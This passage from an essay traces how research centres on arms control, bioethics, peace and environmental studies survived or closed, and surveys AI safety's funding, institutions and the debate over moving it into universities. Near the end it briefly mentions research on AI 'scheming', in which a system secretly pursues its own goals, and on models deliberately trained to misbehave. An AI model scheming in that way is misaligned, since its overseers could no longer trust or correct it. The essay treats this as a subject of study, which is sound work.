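MacArthur tried to change this with a programme it launched in 2002, planning to spend $7 million a year on science and security. Nine American universities shared about $10.4 million in the first round, with grants ranging from $707,000 for MIT to $1.35 million each for Illinois, Princeton and Stanford. Cornell, Princeton, Illinois, Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech said they would use the money for tenured posts, and agreed to keep paying for them if MacArthur stopped after three years. The other four planned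 to support existing positions or hire postdoctoral researchers. But many recipients ended up using the money for existing posts, so the programme may have added fewer permanent jobs than the announcement suggested.

MacArthur's condition was still easier to enforce than Ford's, because a university can quietly leave out a yearly transfer to a small programme but would have trouble ignoring a tenured professor. Once the professor retires, the department can hire someone who works on something else, so MacArthur's condition then depends, like Ford's, on somebody remembering the promise.

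MacArthur eventually stopped funding nuclear security. It had spent $460 million on the field over three decades before its final push from 2015 to 2020. Its own evaluation found that the number of nuclear weapons had barely changed and that the international system for controlling them was "considerably weaker" than at the start. In 2022, after deciding to withdraw, MacArthur announced another $21 million to strengthen and diversify the field. A funder of that size is very hard to replace, and the university centres had to look for new money at the same time as everyone else.

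### Minerva and Monterey

Government money could disappear even faster. On 7 March 2025 the Pentagon (2025) announced that it was scrapping its portfolio of social science research. It ended 91 studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. According to Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap", but the cancelled studies also covered extremism and disinformation.

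The cuts ended the Minerva Research Initiative, which had paid for Jason Lyall's study of airstrikes. Minerva had awarded about $47 million in its last round and had survived an attempt to close it in the final year of President Trump's first term, according to Social Science Space, a news site for social scientists. This time the Defense Department ended existing grants as well as the competition for new ones. Nicholas Evans (2025), a researcher, wrote in the defence magazine Breaking Defense that he had lost three projects funded by the department, including one on AI policy funded by the Army. Evans has a stake in the matter, but the cancellations are not in dispute. Tenured professors could presumably keep their jobs and look for other funders, but the assistants whose salaries came from the grants were in a weaker position.

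The trouble at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in Monterey, California, began with a shortage of students rather than with government. The institute trained specialists in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, along with translators and diplomats. It belonged to Middlebury College in Vermont, the college that had created an environmental studies major in 1965. In August 2025 the trustees voted to end the institute's residential degrees by the summer of 2027. Ian Baucom, the college's president, blamed falling enrolment and several years of large deficits in *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*. He insisted that the decision was purely financial and did not reflect on the quality of the teaching.

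The Addison Independent's *College concluding some programs, courses at graduate school in Monterey* (2025) reported that the institute had 440 students, about half of Middlebury's original target of 850. It also cited a faculty motion that attributed more than $25 million a year of the college's operating losses to the institute. About 130 people in Monterey would lose their jobs, according to *What will it mean to close the Institute* (2025) in the student newspaper, The Middlebury Campus.

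Middlebury kept the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre on the same campus. The centre is named after a donor who gave it a large endowment in 2007, according to the encyclopedia article *James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies*. The research and the degree had the same subject and the same owner, but only the degree depended on tuition. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as these histories offer. It is limited evidence, though, because the trustees had decided to keep every centre that was "self-sustaining", so one with its own money was bound to survive.

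The degree may survive too. Soka University of America (2026), a private university in southern California, announced in August 2026 that it would take over the campus and continue the master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies from autumn 2027. The two institutions expected to complete the sale in September. Soka is already accepting applications, but according to its *Apply to the Monterey Institute*, it does not yet have its accreditor's approval for the programmes or permission to sponsor foreign students' visas. More than 40 per cent of the institute's students come from abroad.

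Middlebury says the sale will create opportunities for "some faculty and staff", so students who enrol in 2027 may have different teachers, though their degree will keep its old title. The research centre next door will belong to Middlebury, a college in Vermont.

### Bioethics inside the government

The bioethics units that lost staff or leaders in 2025 were in the federal government, not in universities, but university review boards depend on some of them for guidance. That spring, the Trump administration disbanded the committee that had since 2003 advised the health department on protecting research subjects. According to *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025), the committee's recent work had covered research on children and the use of artificial intelligence.

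The government also laid off the director of the office that oversees review boards and cut its staff to about 10 people, when full staffing would be about 40. Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, points out that the office was already understaffed before the cuts, which was one reason it inspected so few boards. Steinbrook works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the cuts, but the Government Accountability Office had also found in 2023 that inspections were rare. Universities may also have less money for their own boards, because they have lost research grants and the overhead payments that come with them.

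The bioethics department at the National Institutes of Health has survived, but its staff now know that the government can remove their chair. Christine Grady writes in the department's *Bioethics Bulletin* (2025) that the institutes removed her as chair and that she retired after the reassignment they offered her "never materialized". The department still has nine faculty members and an acting chief, advises on cases in the institutes' hospital, and offers two-year fellowships.

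The rules on research with human subjects remain in force despite these cuts. A university must still send a proposed experiment to a review board, which gives bioethicists some work. But the federal office that checks whether the boards review experiments well now has far fewer people.

### The end of Northland College

Northland College put the environment at the centre of its teaching in 1970, partly because it needed students, but 55 years later it had too few to stay open. In 2024 its leaders tried to save it by cutting more than 30 majors to eight and reducing the faculty from about 43 to 29, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's (WPR) *Northland College leaders say campus will remain open*. They kept natural resources and environmental humanities and aimed for about 400 students. Only about 300 enrolled that autumn, down from 450 a year earlier, according to WPR's *Northland College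 Ashland will close end of school year*. In February 2025 the trustees voted unanimously to close the college at the end of the academic year (Northland College, 2025).

The college still had an endowment, but this did not save it. Donors had restricted what remained to specific purposes, so the college could not use it to cover deficits, a Northland official explained in WPR's *Declaring financial emergency, Northland College delays decision on whether to close*. Such restrictions protect donors' wishes while an institution is healthy, but they do little to protect a programme once the college can no longer pay its bills.

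Sterling College in Vermont, which specialized in environmental studies, ended its degree programs after the spring of 2026. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, reported that the college had fewer than 40 students and about 30 staff. Sterling had taken in students from Green Mountain College, another environmental college in Vermont, when that college closed in 2019. Sterling's students could transfer to College of the Atlantic in Maine, which teaches ecology and remains open.

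Small private colleges of every kind are in trouble, so the closures don't show that students have lost interest in the environment. A projection described in WYSU's *More than a quarter of private colleges are at risk of closing* (2026) suggests that many more colleges will close. Environmental studies can absorb such losses better than nonproliferation can, because more than 600 American colleges were already teaching some version of it in 2007. The closures in Wisconsin and Vermont eliminated jobs and ended unusual ways of teaching, but they removed only a tiny part of the field.

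### Public institutes in Europe

Peace research had steadier support in Europe than in America through the end of the Cold War. Institutes in Oslo, Stockholm, Frankfurt and Hamburg kept working while American centres were losing their foundation funding. The Swedish government set up the Stockholm institute in 1966 and still gives it an annual grant. Harris, Fisk and Rank, who surveyed peace studies on both continents in 1998, found that European programmes tended to have enough money and "their own faculty", which was often not true in North America.

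Most of the well-known European institutes are independent of universities, so their survival is evidence that a regular public budget helps an institute last, not that a university home does. A public budget does not guarantee that an institute keeps its identity, however. In 2003 Denmark merged Copenhagen's peace research institute into a larger institute for international studies.

The closest American equivalent, the United States Institute of Peace, did much worse. Congress created it in 1984 and funded it as an independent body. At the end of March 2025 the Trump administration fired most of its staff in a late-night email. Both the Stockholm and Washington institutes relied on public money, so the source of the money cannot explain the difference. It may matter more whether successive governments accept that an institute should exist, even when they dislike its conclusions.

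### Which features went with survival

Endowed centres have lasted best. Those at Harvard, Stanford, Cornell and Monterey are all still open. But Ford picked universities it already thought strong, and Harvard, Stanford and Cornell are rich enough to fund a small centre through a bad decade. Northland could not have done so. There are too few cases to tell how much of the centres' survival was due to their endowments and how much to their universities' wealth.

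A centre's power to hire seems to matter less for keeping it open than for keeping people at work on its subject. Cornell's programme stayed open for decades with little hiring power, but by 2003 it had no doctoral students working on nuclear weapons. A centre without its own posts also depends more on its university's goodwill. The Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks from AI, was in this position before Oxford closed it in 2024.

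Student demand can support a large field, but it is risky for a single specialized institution to depend on it. Northland, for example, lost a third of its students in one year. Demand for medical ethics is safer because schools require students to take it. A medical school that closed its bioethics centre would still need someone to teach the course, though not necessarily an ethicist.

The Hastings Center has lasted since 1969 without a university, an accreditor or a captive audience of students, and it still publishes its journal.

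## Where AI safety stands in universities now

By late 2026 AI safety had research centres at several universities, but much of the work took place in companies and non-profits. One of the field's best-known training programmes was not part of any university. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which helped start the field, closed in 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

### Centres old and new

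The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to make AI systems act on what people actually want. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, founded it in 2016, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, immediately backed it with $5.6 million over two years. Russell was already a professor, and computer science departments hire their own staff and have plenty of students, so the centre could start without Berkeley first recognizing a new subject.

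Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in Washington, D.C., is closer to the arms-control model. It studies what AI and other new technologies mean for national security and advises policy-makers. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found it in 2019. Adjusted for inflation, that is about twice what the Ford Foundation appropriated for university work on arms control in 1973. Both centres got much of their early money from one donor, so it is hard to tell from them whether universities would have paid for this work themselves.

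The same foundation now funds a centre at Carnegie Mellon University called CoRe Safe AI (Conceptual Research on Safe AI). Its researchers welcome experiments on today's chatbots but worry that such experiments draw attention away from problems that will appear only in later systems. They try to identify those problems in advance. A company has less reason to fund this work than to fund research on the model it is about to sell.

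In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a state-backed centre at Binghamton University. It will test frontier systems independently, do research and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Its researchers will study whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, and CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) calls it the first centre of its kind in the country. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that new state rules on safety and transparency are due in January.

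The New York centre will draw on more than 80 researchers, who will stay at their own institutions and share the supercomputers of Empire AI, a state research initiative (Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026)). Wing is also Columbia University's executive vice president for research (Keswani's *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (2026)). Many environmental studies programmes similarly began with teachers borrowed from other departments. Borrowing people lets a centre start quickly, but the researchers' own departments still decide whom to hire and promote.

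Some centres count as AI safety only under the wide definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. Northwestern University opened one in 2022 to make machine learning safer and fairer. An institute at Underwriters Laboratories, which is known for testing products, committed $7 million over three years and shares the leadership of the research, according to Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* (2022). The University of Cincinnati started a humanities centre on AI in 2025 with nearly $500,000 from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Its College of Arts and Sciences added $165,000, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Humanities focused AI center launches at UC* (2025). The total is small compared with Georgetown's, but about a quarter of it is the university's own money.

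Norway has put its new AI safety centre outside the universities, as several European countries did with peace research. Simula, a research institute, set up the Centre for AI Security and Safety in February 2026. One of its laboratories studies deliberate attacks on AI systems and another studies unintended harm.

### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, gave it enough money for three years. He later endowed the nonproliferation centre in Monterey, but he funded the Oxford institute through grants that had to be renewed.

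The early staff of the Future of Humanity Institute took on whatever work would pay. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), an insider, recalls a European project on the ethics of human enhancement and, later, research on insurance risk for the reinsurer Amlin. Until 2016, the Oxford Martin School provided about 60 per cent of the institute's funding, Amlin 20 per cent and private donors the rest.

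Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities, made the institute famous and much richer. Elon Musk gave £1 million for AI research in 2015, according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 money came from the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. The institute grew to about 40 people.

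The faculty housed the institute and controlled its appointments, though by then most of the researchers were not philosophers. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. One small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2021 the institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organization that is still influential. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

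By then the faculty had stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website dates this freeze to 2020, after "increasing administrative headwinds". The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty sometimes relaxed the freeze after negotiation. Even so, a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent. A researcher who had forecast the spread of Covid-19 found a donor willing to pay for a larger project, but the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers.

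People at the institute attributed the conflict to a clash of values. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers judged work by papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom thought the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another after forty years, whereas he wanted to change subjects quickly. He later called the result "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement to The Guardian that the Oxford Times quoted.

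The institute also made enemies through its own conduct. Sandberg concedes, "We did not invest enough in university politics", and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a visitor's forgotten SIM card. Oxford reacted badly when the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter criticizing Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year.

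In January 2023, after learning that someone else was about to release a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, Bostrom published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. During the suspension Bostrom, the institute's director, could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else.

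Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, had learned of the closure a few weeks earlier, when a university IT worker asked him to return his computer. Senior staff had tried to move the institute to an Oxford college or the physics department. They had also considered leaving Oxford, but were reluctant to give up its name.

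Oxford has said little in public about the closure. It said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after doing so to close the institute. It also recognized the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave its lack of capacity to manage the institute as its reason and denied that the email had anything to do with the closure.

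Nearly all the detail comes from people who worked at the institute, and the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, so it is impossible to say how much the rules mattered compared with the institute's behaviour or the email. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. The rules alone are not enough to explain what happened either, because the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly broad questions in the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. He describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand.

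Money could not have saved the institute, even as an endowment, because the institute could not appoint people without the faculty's consent. Its short contracts also made it easier to close, since a university can close an institute without dismissing anyone if nearly everyone's job is due to end soon. Sandberg defends these contracts, which lasted two or three years, because they let the institute take a chance on unusual people. Only about 30 per cent of those it hired were offered an extension.

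### Courses and fellowships

Students teach one another some AI safety. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a club at the University of Virginia, advertised introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy for autumn 2026. A club can change its syllabus in a week, but its organizers graduate after a few years, and their successors may lose interest. A course like Stanford's on arms control is easier to keep going because a professor is responsible for it.

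Through its *Field Building Projects*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit outside the university, offers newcomers teaching materials, workshops, competitions and fellowships. It also runs a computing cluster. A lecturer can use the teaching materials without waiting for a department to design a new degree.

Doctoral students usually write theses on AI safety within an established subject. The Future of Humanity Institute's doctoral scholarships, launched in 2018, went to Oxford students in fields including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. As in demography, graduates can apply for jobs in ordinary departments, although employers cannot tell from the name of the degree that a graduate knows anything about AI safety.

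The more specific credential in AI safety is often a fellowship. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers who supervise their projects. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and the admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI.

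A MATS fellowship can help someone get a job because an employer knows that the programme chose them over many others, and can ask their mentor how the project went. This matters in a field where many applicants are self-taught and have no obvious qualification. Alex Altair, who recruited for a small research team, told Transformer that when a stranger applies, he has to vet "a random person from the internet", while someone he already knows is much easier to take on. Arms-control fellowships helped applicants in a similar way, and MATS shares their main weakness, that a small circle of people decides who looks promising.

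Fellowships may not substitute for degrees for much longer. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that "academia is not hurting for students". If Jacobs is right about how deans decide what to pay for, this student demand gives them a reason to create courses and posts.

### Who pays and who does the work

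The foundation Open Philanthropy supplied much of the early money. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from about $1 million in 2015 to a peak of about $82 million in 2021. The increase was uneven, partly because single grants could be very large. In 2017, $30 million of the $43 million it spent went to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit and later became one of the leading frontier labs.

Coefficient Giving, as it is now called, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to universities, non-profits and individual researchers working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, a publication it also mainly funds. Coefficient grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Other donors from the movement support many AI safety training programmes.

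Dependence on a few donors has already caused trouble. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. FTX's recipients had almost no warning, whereas MacArthur took years to withdraw from nuclear security and made final grants.

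Governments became major funders in 2023. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Britain's research agency ARIA later committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and Australia promised A$29.9 million over four years for another. In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

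A grand total of these figures would mean little, because some are budgets that ministers announced and others are grants that recipients have already spent. Adding up the records also tends to exaggerate how fast the field has grown, since large recent announcements are easier to find than small early grants, which often left little trace. Even so, governments have clearly become funders, because their commitments are large by the field's standards and did not exist a few years earlier.

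Some government money for AI safety bypasses universities. Britain's institute employs its own researchers and tests models itself. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have had little interest in research on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems act in line with human values. Private investors have also begun to fund some safety work. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, raised $50 million in 2025.

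AI safety researchers, like their funding, are spread across many institutions. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted to AI safety alone, so for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected papers from 35 organizations and from individual researchers. The organizations included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Redwood Research, the British government's institute, and university groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Tsinghua.

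At least 24 more safety organizations started in 2024, many with five or fewer people. Groups this small can choose a narrow problem and start immediately, but they have few reserves if a grant ends.

AI safety research is not necessarily more secure in a large company than in a university. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders left and a month after Oxford closed Bostrom's institute.

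### Computing power, salaries and the freedom to publish

Academic researchers once had most of what they needed to study advanced AI. Less than a decade before Transformer's article, a university group could train a language model on a handful of specialized chips. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 such chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

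Most safety experiments do not require training a frontier model from scratch. A researcher can study a smaller model, or one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But an academic who wants to know whether the newest model will deceive its users may have to wait until it is on sale, and even then usually cannot look inside it. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. Yet some company employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

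Shared computers solve only part of this problem. Empire AI can give a professor in Buffalo more chips than the department could afford, but not access to OpenAI's unreleased models. A company that grants access can also withdraw it, as the Pentagon temporarily did with Jason Lyall's data.

An American doctoral student in computer science receives roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The gap is smaller for professors, but this is the relevant comparison for a 25-year-old deciding whether to start a doctorate. Even generous donations may not close the gap, because universities have pay scales. The Future of Humanity Institute had millions of pounds but still had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay scales.

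In return, academics can publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who looked for unflattering implications in papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than accuracy. Researchers learned to avoid projects they doubted they could publish. A former researcher there also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

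These accounts come from a few people who left one company, at least one of whom asked not to be named for fear of retaliation. They describe self-censorship like that which Egeland and Pelopidas found in nuclear think tanks, but with a more direct cause, since an AI company can refuse to release a paper. A professor who studies a public model doesn't need a company's approval to publish. Non-profits such as Redwood and Apollo Research try to combine this freedom with the speed of a company, but they need donors.

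### How closed is the field?

Many people in AI safety know one another well, and many live in London or around San Francisco. They meet through student groups, online forums, career advice services, forecasting projects and prize competitions, which also spread the field's ideas about which risks matter. Transformer describes researchers who share offices and houses, and sometimes have romantic relationships, with people at the companies or foundations whose work they might need to criticize. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has a founder and several researchers who came from frontier labs, and has hired people from organizations that fund the field.

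Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. The article relies on interviews and examples, so it cannot show how often friendship has changed a conclusion. Its criticism is somewhat more credible because Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and much of the field, which gives the publication more reason to play down the problem than to exaggerate it.

Larger studies have measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the neighbouring field that covers topics such as bias, fairness and accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to remove papers that did not belong. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45 per cent used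 only safety terms, 46 per cent used only ethics terms and the rest used both.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Much of the collaboration between the two fields depended on a few people. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share within one field rose to 91 per cent. The links between the fields were also concentrated in a few papers, with 5 per cent of papers accounting for more than 85 per cent of them.

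Individual researchers are less divided than the 83 per cent suggests. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the result probably depends heavily on how the analysis treats them. The study may therefore exaggerate the split among people who attend conferences. It also leaves out preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, so it misses people who publish only preprints and forum posts, and they may be the most isolated in the field.

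Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers and found more common ground. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety researchers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. But both groups worried about opaque systems, results that others could not reproduce and weak governance, so they had evidently studied some of the same problems for years without working together.

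Isolation causes practical problems. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of an AI model do. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer sees a similar danger in studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare these studies to attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

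People in the field reply that ordinary academic publishing is too slow for the subject. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and says that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center describes the view of someone who expects human-level AI within two years and sees writing papers as a waste of time. Most machine learning researchers don't wait for conferences either. They now post preprints and often discuss them online long before a conference takes place.

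Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had ChatGPT write their reviews that ICML, a major conference, published a statement condemning the practice. An author can get detailed comments within days on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. For an experiment on a model that its developer will replace in six months, quick comments may well be more useful than a careful review that arrives after the replacement.

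But quick review does not have to come from friends. To join the Alignment Forum, even professional alignment researchers must earn the trust of existing members, partly by posting on LessWrong. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said they were too busy and did not know how to write such papers. They also told him, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

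## The arguments for and against moving AI safety into universities

Krueger's colleagues saw no need to write for people they did not already know. Those who want more AI safety work in universities think it does need outsiders. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Research gets better when people outside the researchers' own circle review it.
2. The public and governments trust universities more than they trust AI companies or small non-profits.
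3. A university post protects someone who criticizes an AI company.
4. Universities train successors, so the work continues after its founders leave.
5. AI safety should therefore do more of its work in universities.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that no other kind of institution could provide the same things as well or as cheaply.

### Review, trust, dissent and successors

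Outside review has a good record, but one of the best examples is outside review of university research. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists led by Stanford's Paul Berg worried that combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous bacteria. They asked colleagues to pause the work and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to propose safety rules. The National Institutes of Health based its June 1976 guidelines on those proposals.

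The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the evening the guidelines came out, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. A local board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, and Harvard and MIT scientists had to explain their plans to it. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which the federal rules did not require. The city council passed an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the extra scrutiny evidently did not drive research away.

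Non-biologists still found something to add after the biologists had examined the risks among themselves. Joining a university does not guarantee that kind of review, but it does give researchers colleagues who don't share their field's assumptions and who have a say in hiring and promotion. For a field as close-knit as AI safety, such colleagues may be more useful than peer review at computer science conferences, which is often poor.

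Reviewers also need people to act on their findings. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found little scientific evidence that polygraph tests could detect lies. Courts mostly refused to admit the results as evidence, but the same office estimated that American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen staff.

The premise about trust has some support. In a Pew survey cited by Transformer, the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest. But companies employ scientists too, and not all AI safety researchers call themselves scientists. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment work as "very fringe", in Krueger's words. Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A professorship would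 probably reduce this suspicion, because the researcher would have met a standard that other academics recognize.

A professor who warns about AI may also be easier to believe than a company, because the professor has less to gain commercially. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing". Their leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then present their own safety research as the reason to let them build it first. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these warnings are sincere.

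If Evans is right, however, bioethicists' standing with government fell after the 1980s even though they held university posts. When university energy centres did not disclose who had funded their reports, a famous name on the cover could lead readers to trust the work more than it deserved.

The record on dissent is mixed too. Many university physicists refused to work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. After the Second World War, however, the FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee used selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies against members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which lobbied for civilian control of nuclear research. Officials often refused to show the members' lawyers relevant information. Issues in Science and Technology calls the academic community a "weak but visible counterbalance" to nuclear secrecy.

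An AI company cannot investigate a critical professor as the FBI could, but it can withdraw access to its models, end a grant or offer the professor a job. Frazier and Chandar (2026) report in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that friends and colleagues have left academic posts, including some at their own universities, Stanford and Texas. The two have an interest in defending their choice to stay, but the worry about departures is reasonable. Tenure protects critics from dismissal but doesn't stop them from leaving. It also covers few of the people doing the work, as the short contracts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute showed.

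The evidence that universities train successors is better. The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* lists where 41 former members of Harvard's arms-control programme worked next. About half were at universities, and seven were working for the American government or its army. Of the eleven who arrived in 1973, three were in government five years later, at the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the White House science office.

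Harvard chose promising people, so some would have reached these posts without its help. Their influence also depended on who was in power. The Harvard Crimson reported that fewer people were moving between the centre and Washington under Reagan. Paul Doty explained that there "just wasn't that much going on" in Washington on arms control.

Non-profits can also supply much of this. The Hastings Center published and criticized freely without a university, and MATS trains newcomers to AI safety. But non-profits cannot easily offer a post that lasts for decades even if a donor loses interest. The argument for universities is therefore strongest for people who need that security, such as critics of companies and teachers, and weaker for a team that wants to run experiments for two years.

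### Careers, models and respectability

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Academic careers reward questions that lead to publications, even when other questions are more urgent.
2. Universities act slowly.
3. The most capable AI models are in companies.
4. People who want to be respectable soften their warnings.
5. AI safety should therefore do its urgent work elsewhere.

The premise about careers is well supported where an older department controls hiring and promotion, as it did for specialists in environmental studies and nuclear weapons policy. AI safety researchers would have less trouble in computer science, which already accepts much of the field's technical work. But someone who studies how governments might verify a pause in AI development could find that no department considers the subject part of its field.

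Tenured professors have much more freedom. Doty was a biochemist when he took up arms control, and nobody could dismiss him for it. But young researchers have to publish in the accepted journals for years to get tenure, and by then they may have lost interest in work those journals don't publish. Other employers also distort researchers' choice of questions, as OpenAI's review of its researchers' papers reportedly did.

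Some kinds of AI safety research depend more than others on access to the best models. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* names several that benefit greatly from a company's models and computers. One is testing whether a new model could help someone carry out a specific attack, and whether the safeguards would stop it. Another is building "model organisms", AI models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies. A third is scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Frazier writes that OpenAI's staff use models months ahead of those available to the public, so a professor who studies the newest public model is already behind.

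Cornell's researchers could study even a war in progress from open sources, so secrecy was less of an obstacle in arms control than one might expect. Researchers can likewise work on AI law, theory or the behaviour of public models outside companies. Secrecy is a good reason to keep some experiments in companies, but it has little bearing on where other researchers should work.

Bioethics best supports the fear that a field softens its warnings as it becomes respectable, if Callahan is right that bioethics won acceptance by being friendly to medicine. Arms control is weaker evidence against universities, because most specialists had turned away from disarmament while advising governments, before the university centres existed. People soften their warnings when they want a powerful audience to keep listening, and they are at least as tempted to do so inside a company, where a communications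 team reads the draft.

### Doctorates, centres and the forecasts for 2027

The most important premise is that universities are slow, because how much their slowness matters depends on how soon the danger arrives. People who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 6.8 years from the start of graduate school, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Stanford took 13 years to get from its first arms-control course to a permanent centre.

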